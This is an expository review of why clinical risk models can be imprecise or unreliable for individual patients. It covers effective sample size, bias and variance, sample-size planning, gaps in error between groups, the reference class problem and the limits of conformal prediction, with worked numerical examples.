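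The straight line avoids this trade-off only because the developer assumes that the relationship stays linear far from most of the data. If blood pressure actually stops rising at age 80, the fitted line hardly changes, because only about 2% of the patients are older than that. At age 95, the line is then about 7 mmHg too high, which makes the squared bias about 50, while the variance is only 1.3.

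### Effective sample size

The "equivalent number of patients" in the table has a name, the effective sample size. The average outcome of N identical patients has a variance equal to their outcome variance divided by N. Setting this equal to the variance of the model's prediction and solving for N gives

effective sample size = outcome variance / prediction variance

For the straight line, σ² cancels and leaves an effective size of 1/(1/n + (x − x̄)²/S), which is 1,000 at age 60 and 75 at age 95. In linear regression with any number of features, the effective size is the inverse of the leverage, a standard measure of how extreme a patient's features are. Thomassen and colleagues point out that for the patients in the training data, the harmonic mean of the effective sizes is n/p, where p is the number of parameters. With 1,000 patients, the harmonic mean is 500 for a model with two parameters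 and 50 for a model with twenty.

One example uses 1,214 of the heart-attack patients in GUSTO-I, of whom 28 arrived at hospital in shock. For those 28 patients, the effective sample sizes ranged from 25 to 28 in a linear regression on age and shock, and from 22 to 56 in a logistic regression for death within 30 days. Telling a patient in shock that the prediction comes from a study of 1,214 people would overstate how much the researchers knew about such cases.

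A developer could raise these effective sizes by leaving shock out of the model. Patients in shock would then count as similar to everyone else of their age, so their effective sizes would jump. But shock strongly predicts death, so their predictions would become more precise and less accurate. Effective size depends on which features the model uses to define similarity. A later paper, *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions* (Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues, 2025), describes an imagined conversation in which a doctor explains that a prediction rests on a certain number of people of similar age and health, and the patient asks whether any of them were women.

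### Five models of the same heart-attack patients

Most machine-learning models, unlike regression, have no formula for the prediction variance, so Thomassen and colleagues estimate it with a form of bootstrapping. They use the trained model to predict each patient's risk, then randomly draw a new set of outcomes from those risks. They retrain the model on the new outcomes and repeat the process 200 times. The spread of a patient's 200 predictions gives the prediction variance for that patient. For a yes-or-no outcome with predicted risk p, the outcome variance is p(1 − p).

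They applied this to five models, all trained on the same 23,034 American patients and fifteen candidate features from GUSTO-I, and measured the AUC on 17,796 patients from other countries. One of the models, the elastic net, is a logistic regression that penalizes large coefficients. Another, XGBoost, adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the ones before it.

| Model | AUC | Median effective size | Smallest | Largest |
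|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 2,532 | 12 | 63,125 |
| Elastic net | 0.82 | 1,930 | 59 | 6,299 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 353 | 3 | 2,595 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 193 | 2 | 942 |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 4 | 1 | 1,643 |

They have nearly the same AUC. For a patient with a 7% risk of death, the average in this dataset, the standard error of the prediction is √(0.07 × 0.93 / effective size). This is half a percentage point with an effective size of 2,532, and 13 percentage points, nearly twice the risk itself, with an effective size of 4.

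These results support part of the view, because within each model some patients have far less data behind their predictions than others, even with 23,034 people in the dataset. But effective sizes differ just as strikingly between models, and rarity can't explain that, because the patients are the same. Half of all patients had an effective size of 4 or less in the random forest, so most of them must have been fairly ordinary. Thomassen and colleagues ran the random forest on its default settings, though they tuned the elastic net, XGBoost and the neural network, and tuning it might have improved its results.

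How bad the shortage is for regression also depends on what counts as too few. In their earlier paper, Thomassen and colleagues fitted two published regression models to the same 23,034 patients. Only 5 patients had an effective size below 30 in the model with seven predictors, and 16 in the model with fifteen, which is fewer than one in a thousand in both cases. Most developers, however, have far smaller datasets.

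The estimates contain errors, which Thomassen and colleagues checked using simulations based on 2,812 patients, 900 of whom died. In these simulations, they could approximate the true effective sizes. The more familiar bootstrap, which redraws patients rather than outcomes, worked well for logistic regression and the elastic net. Its estimates were somewhat too high for XGBoost, much too high for the random forest and too low for the neural network. Redrawing outcomes was more accurate for these three models, so the researchers used it for the table. They kept each model's tuning settings fixed in the simulations, so the check does not cover the variation from choosing those settings afresh.

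### Effective sizes larger than the dataset

Logistic regression gave some patients an effective size of more than 23,034, and one of them 63,125. All had very low predicted risks. The reason lies in the shape of the model, which fits a linear formula to the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and then converts the result into a risk. Near 0 and 1 the conversion curve is almost flat, so an error in the log-odds hardly moves the risk. To a good approximation,

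prediction variance = (variance of the log-odds) × (p(1 − p))²

Dividing the outcome variance, p(1 − p), by this gives

effective sample size = 1 / ((variance of the log-odds) × p(1 − p))

Three invented patients have risks of 50%, 1% and 0.1%, and the log-odds of each have a variance of 0.04. Their effective sizes are 100, about 2,500 and about 25,000. The model estimates the third patient's log-odds no more precisely than the first's. Measuring the third patient's risk directly with that precision takes far more identical patients, because at a risk of 0.1% nearly all patients survive.

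Effective size may fail to flag some unusual patients. In the sample of 1,214, some young patients had larger effective sizes than patients of average age, although young heart-attack patients are rarer. Thomassen and colleagues acknowledge that very large values under extreme extrapolation are counterintuitive, but say they make sense if risk keeps falling as the model assumes. If it doesn't, an unusual patient whose predicted risk is wrongly low would get a large effective size, making the prediction look more reliable than it is.

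### Intervals for individual risks

An interval around each patient's risk expresses the same uncertainty more directly. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* recommends that models provide one, and notes that estimates are less certain for people with uncommon combinations of features. For one person, the model built on 500 heart-attack patients gave a risk of 0.24 with a 95% interval from about 0.08 to 0.58. The paper also cites work by Fanconi and colleagues on patients starting chemotherapy, in which predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for other ethnic groups.

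The paper does not recommend showing every patient an interval, because some patients find it confusing or distressing, and the same interval can matter to one person and not to another. If the estimated risk of prostate cancer is 0.5% with an interval from 0.1% to 10%, an 85-year-old man with other illnesses may reasonably decline a biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old man may want more tests.

### How many patients a developer would need

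If the problem is too few similar patients, the obvious question is how many would be enough. Standard formulas aim at a model's expected performance across a population, as *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) explains. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, aim at individual predictions instead. For logistic regression, they split the variance of a patient's log-odds into two factors:

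variance of the log-odds = (1/n) × (a number that depends on the patient's features)

The second factor depends on how the features are distributed in the population and how strongly they predict the outcome. A developer can estimate it from a pilot study or an earlier model, choose a target variance and solve for n. Because the width of an interval is roughly proportional to the square root of the variance, halving the width takes about four times as many patients.

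One of their examples is a model that predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes from three yes-or-no features: loss of feeling in the foot, a missing foot pulse, and an earlier ulcer or amputation. The standard formula gives a minimum of 453 participants. With that number, the average 95% interval is 0.08 wide, but the interval for people with a true risk of 0.49 runs from 0.28 to 0.70. Narrowing every interval to 0.1 would take 9,126 participants.

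The widest interval is for people with all three features, who have a risk of 0.49 by Riley and colleagues' equation and make up 2.1% of the population. Riley and colleagues attribute this interval to the least common combination of features, but the rarest combination, at 1.2%, has a risk of 0.24 and a slightly narrower interval by the same formula, from about 0.10 to 0.48. Rarity widens both intervals, but intervals also widen as the risk gets closer to one half, and here that effect outweighs the difference in rarity.

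The extra participants may not be worth recruiting. If doctors start preventive treatment at a risk of 6%, a patient whose risk interval starts at 28% would be treated anyway, and Riley and colleagues judge 453 participants adequate. For a threshold of 20%, they suggest about 1,224.

The second part of *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (2025) extends the method to the time until an event. Riley, Collins and colleagues use data on 220 women with breast cancer to plan a model that predicts recurrence within five years from age, tumour size, tumour grade, affected lymph nodes and menopausal status. The standard minimum of 355 participants gives intervals with an average width of 0.23. They calculate that a study needs about 920 participants to keep intervals to 0.2 or less for all women with a true risk of up to 0.3, whose decision about chemotherapy might depend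 on the estimate. With that sample, the average width across all women falls to 0.14, and the average probability of the lower-risk women being placed on the wrong side of a 20% threshold falls from 0.18 to 0.12.

Women who had not reached menopause made up 26% of the sample. With 920 participants, their predicted risks would differ from their true risks by 0.032 on average, compared with 0.027 for the other women. Riley and colleagues consider this gap small, and it shows that a minority of that size does not necessarily have far too little data.

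Much smaller groups can get less precise predictions, but only if the model treats them as different. In the first part of their work, Riley and colleagues also planned a model of kidney injury in intensive care, where 72% of patients were White and 2% Asian. Without ethnicity among the features, a sample of 511 gave both groups intervals with an average width of 0.17. When they added ethnicity and assumed that the other groups had higher risks than White patients, the standard minimum sample size rose to 795, including about 20 Asian patients. The average width was then 0.13 for White patients and 0.35 for Asian patients. Leaving ethnicity out makes the intervals equal, but if risk does differ by ethnicity, some patients get precise estimates of the wrong risk.

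### Stable predictions that are wrong

The main objection to treating effective sample size, or any interval of this kind, as a measure of accuracy is that it leaves out error from a wrong model. Thomassen and colleagues define effective size on the assumption that the model is correct, and it covers only variance, which they call sampling uncertainty. In the invented example, the straight line has an effective size of 75 at age 95 whether or not blood pressure stops rising at age 80.

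A simulation shows the same thing with realistic data. In *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026) took an existing model of complications in pre-eclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure disorder of pregnancy, and treated its predicted risks as the true ones. They repeatedly drew samples of 456 women, the standard minimum for regression, and trained several kinds of model on them.

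| Model | Average width of 95% interval | Average distance from true risk |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with a ridge penalty | 0.22 | 0.048 |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 0.21 | 0.090 |
| Random forest, deep trees | 0.52 | 0.112 |
| Gradient boosting, deep trees | 0.88 | 0.22 |

The shallow forest was as stable as the penalized regression, but its predictions were almost twice as far from the true risks. Its trees were too simple to reproduce those risks, so it made similar mistakes in every sample. The comparison favours regression because the assumed truth was itself a logistic regression, but it still shows that a prediction can have a narrow interval and a large error. More data also do not help every method equally. When Riley and colleagues increased the sample from 75 to 456, the average interval shrank from 0.42 to 0.22 for the penalized regression but stayed at 0.88 for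 gradient boosting.

Sampling uncertainty also doesn't include the effect of researchers' choices. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) reports that, among 59,400 ovarian cancer models, larger samples greatly reduced sampling uncertainty, but disagreement due to modelling choices and differences between populations remained large. Thomassen and colleagues' five models often gave the same patient quite different risks, and the effective size from any one model does not reflect these differences.

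Defenders of the measure can reply that a low effective size is still a useful warning. Variance is part of the conditional error, so a patient whose prediction rests on the equivalent of four people has reason to distrust it even if the model has the right form. An effective size of 2,500 doesn't show that a prediction is accurate, because bias may be large. Thomassen and colleagues did not test how often low effective sizes go with large errors in practice. They reported AUC and calibration for the validation patients as a whole, not separately for those with the least data behind their predictions.

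## The view that information is missing or differs between patients

Effective sample size describes how precisely a model has estimated a patient's risk from the features it uses. If those features leave out whatever decides the outcome, a precise estimate may be of little use to the patient, and adding more patients with the same recorded features won't make it more useful. Chen and colleagues therefore want developers to check whether a group's errors come from too few patients or too little information before they adjust the model.

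A related argument is that a patient's predicted risk depends partly on choices that have nothing to do with the patient, because hospitals differ in how they measure the same thing and developers differ in how they model the same data.

### Noise from unmeasured variables

The EGFR mutation in lung cancer shows how a missing variable becomes noise. Suppose 12% of patients carry the mutation, 70% of carriers respond to the drug, and 10% of all patients respond. About 2% of non-carriers must then respond. Without a genetic test, the best prediction for everyone is 10%, and the noise is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. In general,

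noise without the test = average noise with the test + variance of the risks that the test would reveal

Here the two terms on the right are 0.041 and 0.049, so the test would remove more than half of the noise. Without the test, the prediction for carriers is 60 percentage points too low, no matter how many patients the developer recruits.

Missing information can also affect some groups more than others. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) gives examples. Fluctuating hormone levels matter for many diagnoses in women, so a model without hormone measurements has a harder task for women than for men. Ultrasound images of obese patients tend to be of lower quality. Instruments can also be less accurate for some people, as pulse oximeters are for people with darker skin. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) concludes more generally that if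 a disease looks different in medical images of different groups, it is not guaranteed to be equally predictable in all of them.

Chest X-rays provide some evidence that this happens. Petersen and colleagues discuss a study by Larrazabal and colleagues in which a model trained only on women still did worse for women than for men on some diseases, including collapsed lung. Breast tissue, which partly hides the chest in a frontal X-ray, might explain this result, since a shortage of women in the training data can't. But the study also found that models generally did better for whichever sex had more patients in the training data, so the number of patients mattered too.

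### Splitting a gap between two groups

Chen and colleagues average the noise, bias and variance within each group and then subtract one group's averages from the other's:

gap in error = difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance

For squared error, the bias term is the squared bias. They prove a similar formula for predictions scored only as right or wrong, with extra weights on the noise and variance.

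The best possible predictor has no bias and no variance, so the gap in its error between groups equals the difference in noise. If the noise differs, the only way to close the gap without new information is to make predictions worse for the group that is easier to predict, by adding bias or variance. Petersen and colleagues call this "leveling down" and consider it especially undesirable in health care.

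Later theoretical work makes similar distinctions. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) traces unavoidable gaps to the data, the learning process and the class of models. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and He, 2023) separates gaps inherent in the data from those that developers introduce. It reports that existing corrections remove the gaps developers introduce well on standard datasets, but leave much room for improvement on the inherent gaps when values are missing.

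A difference in noise between groups does not prove that one of them lacks an important measurement. Noise rises as true risks approach one half, so one group may have more noise because more of its patients have risks near one half, even if the same features imply the same risk in both groups. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, distinguish this case from one in which an unrecorded cause is more common in one group, so that the same features imply different risks. They suggest weighting the test patients so that the groups have similar features before comparing errors. If the gap in errors disappears, the groups' different mix of patients explains it.

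### Learning curves with a floor

To estimate how much of a gap more data would remove, Chen and colleagues train the same kind of model on samples of increasing size and fit a curve to each group's error:

error = a × n^(−b) + floor

Here n is the number of training patients from that group, and a and b describe how large the removable error is and how fast it shrinks. The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data, which contains the noise and any remaining bias.

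In an invented example, a common group makes up 90% of patients and has a floor of 0.10, while a rare group makes up 10% and has a floor of 0.18. Both have a = 1 and b = 0.5, so the first term is 1/√n.

| Patients in total | Error, common group | Error, rare group | Gap | Part of gap above 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.133 | 0.280 | 0.147 | 0.067 |
| 10,000 | 0.111 | 0.212 | 0.101 | 0.021 |
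| 100,000 | 0.103 | 0.190 | 0.087 | 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.100 | 0.180 | 0.080 | 0 |

The first tenfold increase in data cuts the gap by almost a third, but no amount of data at the same 90:10 mix can bring it below 0.08, the difference between the floors.

Recruiting only rare patients narrows the gap faster. If the developer starts with 900 common patients and 100 rare ones, adding 800 rare patients brings each group to 900 and the gap to 0.08. With unlimited rare patients and still only 900 common ones, the gap would fall to 0.047, but only because the common group would still have too little data.

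The curve also assumes that predictions for a group improve only with data from that group. *Representation Matters* (2021) relaxes this assumption by modeling each group's error as a function of both the group's own sample size and the total. Data from one group may have helped the other in Petersen and colleagues' study of Alzheimer's disease and brain scans, where a larger share of women in a training set of fixed size slightly improved predictions for both women and men. They suggest this can happen when the relationship between inputs and outcome is similar in both groups but one group's data are less noisy.

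The hardest part is estimating the floor. In the example, suppose the developer has trained models on between 100 and 1,000 rare patients. Over that range, the curve 0.49 × n^(−0.12), which has no floor, stays within 0.01 of the true curve, which has a floor of 0.18. An error rate of 0.24 measured on 1,000 test patients has a standard error of about 0.014, so the developer could hardly tell the two curves apart. The developer would therefore have little basis for judging whether more data alone could eventually remove all the error or would always leave an error rate of at least 0.18.

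Chen and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and one of their results illustrates it. They predicted book ratings from reviews, with mean squared errors of 0.224 for male authors and 0.358 for female authors. Their fitted curves level off at 0.0011 and 0.0013, which would mean that with enough data a model could predict ratings almost perfectly. This is hard to believe because two people who write similar reviews can give different ratings. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) also notes that extrapolating such curves from pilot data has varied in accuracy.

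### Two early applications

Chen and colleagues tested a model on notes from 25,879 adults in intensive care at one Boston hospital. The model was a logistic regression that predicted whether each patient would die in hospital, using the 10,000 most frequent words in notes from the first 48 hours. Its overall AUC was 0.81. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they were only about 3% of the total and white patients were 71%. The error was highest for the group recorded as "Other", about 15% of patients.

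Differences in death rates probably explain part of this. The death rate was 10.3% for Hispanic patients and 18.4% for the "Other" group. A model that predicted the group's death rate for every patient in it would have average squared errors of 0.09 and 0.15. But the model's error for Black patients was very different from its error for Hispanic patients, although their death rate was almost the same, at 10.9%.

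The researchers then used the words in the notes to identify types of patient. Among those whose notes suggested cancer, error rates ranged from 0.12 for Hispanic patients to 0.30 for the "Other" group. Training on larger samples did not seem to help, so Chen and colleagues recommended collecting more features, such as laboratory results and a more detailed history, though they did not test whether those features would reduce the error.

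This is suggestive but not strong evidence that information is missing. The dataset had only 832 Hispanic patients, so a typical test set would include about 166 of them, and only some of those had cancer. The model also used word frequencies and ignored word order, so it may have missed information in the notes. A model that reads whole sentences might lower the error floor without any new measurements.

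The income study used 32,561 census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The model's false-negative rate, the share of high earners it classed as low earners, differed between men and women. This gap fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records, so a shortage of data caused much of the gap in the smaller samples. The fitted curves implied that a gap of about 0.04 would remain with unlimited data.

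By contrast, more records would have done little to narrow the gap in false positives (low earners whom the model classed as high earners). That gap was about 0.08 with the full training data, and its estimated limit was also about 0.08. As in intensive care, the largest group did not get the best predictions. Men made up two-thirds of the data, but their overall error, measured by the Brier score, was 0.13, compared with 0.06 for women.

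### Later evidence for and against

Eriksson, Ripart and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting seizure outcome after epilepsy surgery*, fitted the same type of curve to a whole medical cohort rather than to separate groups. They predicted which of 797 children would be free of seizures a year after epilepsy surgery. Logistic regression's AUC rose from 0.59 with 20 children to 0.67 with 120, but only to about 0.71 with 400, and the fitted curve predicted little further gain in accuracy up to 2,000 children. A neural network and XGBoost did no better than the regression. The choice of features mattered more, but adding features that did not predict the outcome on their own made the models worse.

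Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues (2026), in *The Ceiling Is in the Channel*, try to estimate the best performance that any model could reach with the recorded variables. They measure balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of sick people and the share of healthy people that a model classifies correctly. Using data on 99,343 hospital stays, they estimate a ceiling of 0.6225 for predicting readmission, and their best model reached 0.6223. For diabetes, with 253,680 survey respondents, the figures were 0.7522 and 0.7518.

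These near-perfect matches are weaker evidence than they look, because the ceiling is estimated from the predicted probabilities of trained models. If a model is well calibrated for equal numbers of sick and healthy people, the formula gives roughly the model's own accuracy, even if the model uses only half the record. Chowdhury and colleagues partly guard against this by checking whether the estimate keeps rising with more training data. It had levelled off for diabetes but was still rising slightly for readmission.

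Their third dataset is more informative because it shows what happens when the variables change. They predicted high blood sugar over recent months in 10,219 adults. The estimated ceiling was 0.711 with questionnaire answers, 0.715 with physical and laboratory measurements, and 0.762 with both. Neither source was clearly better, but each contained information that the other lacked. The researchers did not report whether the extra information helped unusual patients more than others.

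Other results support the view that models fail unusual patients because the training data contain too few similar ones. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, tested a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. Its AUC was 0.986 across 60,998 hospital stays, but 0.81 for 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. The two figures are not directly comparable, because ranking patients who are all quite ill is harder than telling ill patients from healthier ones. But when the researchers added training patients from this subgroup and kept the rest of the data fixed, both the subgroup's AUC and the overall AUC rose. Lack of data therefore caused at least part of the problem, and a developer who blamed only the features would have missed a fix that worked.

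Variance can also make gaps between groups look larger or more reliable than they are. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) retrained models on resampled data and found little difference between groups in most standard fairness datasets once they accounted for this variation. Those datasets cover topics such as income and reoffending, so the result may not apply to medicine. It is still a reason to retrain a model many times before attributing a gap to noise.

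### Measurements that vary within one patient

A blood test measures a patient at one moment, and the result might have been different the next day or on another machine. In *Everything is Varied*, Campagner, Famiglini and colleagues (2022) argue that recruiting more patients does little about this kind of variation unless researchers measure each patient several times.

Researchers trained seven kinds of model to diagnose COVID-19 from the routine blood tests of 1,422 emergency patients. They then changed the test patients' results at random, by amounts typical of natural variation and measurement error. The best AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.69. The original results already contained some natural variation, so adding more may exaggerate the harm.

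When Campagner and colleagues trained models on data that included the simulated variation, the best AUC on the altered results recovered to 0.86, so those results must still have contained most of the information needed for the diagnosis. The first models did badly because their training data lacked this variation, but a developer who saw only the drop to 0.69 might have blamed the blood tests.

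### 59,400 models for the same 100 patients

For *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, a Belgian and Dutch team measured how far a patient's predicted risk depends on choices that users of a model rarely see. The task was to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant, using six features such as age, tumour size and the level of a blood marker called CA125. The team set aside 100 patients from a hospital in Leuven and gave the same 100 patients to every model. They distinguished three kinds of uncertainty:

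- Estimation uncertainty comes from the particular sample of patients. The team drew 100 training samples for every combination of the other choices.
- Model uncertainty comes from the developer's decisions. The team used 33 variants of logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost.
- Applicability uncertainty comes from differences in measurements and populations. The team used six combinations of ways to define tumour size and handle missing CA125 values, and training data from hospitals in Leuven, Rome and Malmö.

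The 594 combinations (33 × 6 × 3), with 100 samples of each, gave 59,400 models. The team repeated this for three training sizes. For each patient, they calculated the width of the range containing the middle 95% of the predicted risks. They also counted how many models disagreed with the majority about whether the patient's risk was above the 10% threshold for recommending surgery. The table gives averages over the 100 patients.

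| Training patients | 95% range, sampling only | 95% range, all sources | Minority decisions, sampling only | Minority decisions, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 1% | 11% |

With one modelling method and one hospital, more data almost eliminated the disagreement. With all the choices included, a 25-fold increase in data reduced the average range only from 0.46 to 0.39. The mean AUC was 0.92 or 0.93 throughout, so it did not reflect this difference. At 10,000 patients, an interval that covers only sampling uncertainty would be about a tenth as wide as the full range.

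Some of this disagreement may be avoidable. Among the models trained on 10,000 patients, AUC ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and a careful developer would reject some of them. The share of malignant tumours was 23% in the Malmö data, 37% in Leuven and 50% in Rome, so recalibrating each model to the hospital that uses it would probably bring some of the predictions closer together. One method of filling in missing CA125 values used the patient's outcome, which a doctor does not know before surgery. On the other hand, the team never changed the six features. A different set would have changed which patients counted as similar, which philosophers call the reference class problem, and might have widened the ranges.

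The larger training sets were also synthetic. The team generated them from data on about 1,000 real patients per hospital, so the results for 10,000 patients depend on how well the synthetic data match real data.

The ranges measure disagreement between models, not how far each model is from the patients' true risks. The team did not sort the 100 patients by density, so the widest ranges may belong to patients with risks near one half, who need not be unusual.

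## The view that no model can promise accuracy for one patient

*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* argues that truly individual risks "do not exist". A predicted risk is the frequency of an event among people with the same feature values, and every person belongs to countless groups of this kind. The 59,400 ovarian cancer models disagreed about individual patients, but none of them could have come closest to a patient's real risk if no such risk exists. On this view, a model can be right or wrong only about groups, and doctors should judge it by how well it works across many patients.

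A mathematical result also supports this view. Without assumptions about the population, no method can guarantee accurate predictions for every possible combination of patient characteristics unless the predictions are too vague to use. Both arguments are sound, but they rule out less than they seem to.

### One patient in many groups

In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) considers the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. An insurer would estimate it from the death rate among people who match Sam on a few characteristics. The table shows this calculation with invented numbers.

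| Group that includes Sam | People | Deaths within a year | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the database | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Men aged 60 to 64 | 30,000 | 360 | 1.2% |
| Men aged 60 to 64 who smoke | 4,500 | 108 | 2.4% |
| Men aged 60 to 64 who exercise daily | 6,000 | 36 | 0.6% |
| Men aged 60 to 64 who do both | 600 | 9 | 1.5% |
| The same, with an earlier heart attack | 12 | 1 | 8.3% |

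Sam belongs to every group in the table, and each percentage is the correct death rate for its group. The reference class problem is how to choose which group's rate to use for Sam. The choice between smokers and daily exercisers is difficult because neither group contains the other, and one group's death rate is four times the other's.

Matching Sam on every characteristic soon leaves too few men to estimate his risk. The 600 men who both smoke and exercise are enough, but also matching on the heart attack leaves only 12 men, one of whom died. That is compatible with a risk anywhere from 0.2% to 38%. Dawid considers whether the death rate would settle at a "deep" risk as more information was added. He finds little evidence that it would, and such evidence would be hard to gather because the matching group shrinks until only Sam is left. With enough detail the risk might even become 0 or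 1, just as someone who knew the position of every molecule in the thumb, the coin and the air might be able to predict a coin toss.

Treating probability as a degree of belief about one person, rather than as a frequency, doesn't avoid the reference class problem. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it also affects the main interpretations of probability other than frequentism. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors read probabilities as degrees of belief about individual cases. Devanesan (2023) replies in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that the real difficulty remains, because the doctor must still decide which objective considerations to take into account.

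The choice of group still matters. Dawid concludes that a risk is always relative to some information, and that people with more detailed information should use it. The smokers' 2.4% is correct as an average of the risks for those who exercise daily (1.5%) and those who don't (2.5%). Similarly, a doctor who knows that a lung cancer patient carries the EGFR mutation has no reason to use the response rate for patients in general.

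A patient's true risk means the true risk for people with a given set of features. Because of the reference class problem, nobody can define a true risk for the patient alone. But a model that predicts 20% for people with certain features is still wrong about that group if half of them have the event, and outcome data can reveal the error.

### What group frequencies can settle

Dawid also works in the opposite direction, starting with forecasts for individual cases and asking which frequencies they should match. Suppose it rains on every odd-numbered day and no others, and a forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain. The forecasts match the overall frequency of rain, but not the frequency on odd-numbered days, which is 100%. Dawid's strictest requirement is that forecasts match the frequencies in every subset of cases that one could pick out using the forecaster's own information, such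 as Tuesdays that follow two wet days.

Two forecasters who use the same information and both meet this requirement must, in the long run, give almost identical forecasts. Given that information, group frequencies therefore nearly determine individual risks. But this holds only as the number of forecasts grows without bound, and anyone could change the forecasts for a few people without violating the requirement. No forecasting method can guarantee in advance that it will meet the requirement.

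Some of the disagreement among the 59,400 models can therefore be tested. For example, there might be 2,000 patients for whom one model predicts a much higher cancer risk than another, 30% on average rather than 15%. If 16% of those patients turn out to have cancer, the first model's predictions are too high for that group, and the developer can correct them. Repeating such checks reduces disagreement across a population, but it can't settle a disagreement about one woman, because she has only one outcome.

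### Benefit across a population

*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* defends, on practical grounds, the use of models whose individual estimates are uncertain: better results across a population, for example in cost-effectiveness, are enough to justify using a model. Two models may then be equally beneficial even though one recommends treatment for a patient and the other doesn't, and the paper argues that medicine may have to accept this.

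Decision theory helps to explain why such disagreements can cost less than they appear to. Manski (2021), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, studies a doctor who must choose between surveillance and aggressive treatment, where treatment is better if the probability of illness exceeds a threshold. The expected regret is

probability of choosing the worse option × how much worse it is

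In a simple version, the loss from a wrong choice is proportional to the distance between the patient's risk and the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10%. If a patient's risk is 12% and half of all possible training samples lead to the wrong choice, the regret is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, in invented units. If another patient's risk is 50% and a tenth of samples lead to the wrong choice, the regret is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04. The choice varies much more between samples for the first patient, but the second patient's regret is four times as large.

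Manski averages over training samples while holding the patient's features fixed, so his method can be applied to unusual patients too. The population-utility defence averages over patients, so, like the population-average error, it can hide harm to unusual patients. If a model helps each of 97 common patients by 1 unit and harms each of 3 unusual ones by 10 units, the total benefit is 97 − 30 = 67 units, and the model is judged worth using. A hospital that could recognize the 3 unusual patients would do better to use the model only for the other 97.

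The defence also requires evidence that the particular model in use is beneficial. The ovarian cancer team measured relative utility, a score with a maximum of 1, where zero or less means the model has no value for decisions. Among the models trained on 10,000 patients, the median was 0.18, but the scores ranged from −1.5 to 0.84. All of these models had an AUC of at least 0.83, so a respectable AUC did not guarantee any benefit. The team also wants doctors to discuss the uncertainty with patients and treat the prediction as one input to a shared decision.

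### Ninety per cent coverage on average

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the patient's outcome, such as a blood pressure between 123 and 157. Its coverage is the probability that it does. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes split conformal prediction, a simple way to get 90% coverage from any model.

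The developer trains the model on some of the patients and sets aside the rest, say 999. For each of the 999, the developer calculates how far the prediction was from the outcome, then sorts these misses from smallest to largest. If the 900th miss is 17 millimetres of mercury, each new patient's interval is the prediction plus or minus 17. A new patient's miss is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 900th. This holds for any model as long as the new patient comes from the same population as the 999, though a poor model's intervals will be wide.

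This 90% is an average over patients. Suppose that coverage is 91.2% for 97% of patients and 50% for the other 3%. The average is

0.97 × 0.912 + 0.03 × 0.50 = 0.90

and the guarantee holds. Such a split could easily arise. If the misses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 for common patients and 25 for unusual ones, an interval of plus or minus 17 covers about 91% of the first group and 50% of the second. The unusual patients would need plus or minus 41. Barber and colleagues point out that coverage could even be zero for everyone under 25, provided that it was high enough for older patients. With a 90% guarantee, this could happen to any group that makes up no more than a tenth of the population.

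### Why exact coverage at every point is impossible

A patient would prefer conditional coverage, which means at least 90% coverage among people with exactly the same features, whatever those features are. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) proved a version of an earlier result by Lei and Wasserman, also restated by Barber and colleagues, that rules out a useful guarantee of this kind. If a method guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution of patients and outcomes, its intervals have infinite expected length for almost every set of features, except those that have a positive probability of occurring exactly.

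The reason is that a dataset contains no information about a small enough region. Around a patient with features x, we can draw a region so small that only one person in 100 million falls inside it. With 10,000 training patients, the chance that any of them lies in the region is at most 1 in 10,000. A second population could be identical except that everyone inside the region has a blood pressure of 300. The training data would almost certainly look the same in both populations, so the method would give the same interval. Since the guarantee covers the second population too, the interval at x must contain 300 about 90% of the time. The same argument works for 400 or any other number, so the interval must usually contain each of them.

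For yes-or-no outcomes, Vovk's result implies that a method with 90% conditional coverage must include "yes" in at least 90% of its predictions and "no" in at least 90%. At least 80% of its predictions would therefore include both outcomes and so be useless.

An interval for a patient's risk, rather than for the outcome, faces a related limit. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves that such intervals cannot be shorter than a certain length without assumptions about the data's distribution. If no two patients have identical features, data from a population where everyone has a 20% risk can look just like data from one where 20% of people are certain to have the event, the rest are certain not to, and the two groups are finely mixed across all feature values.

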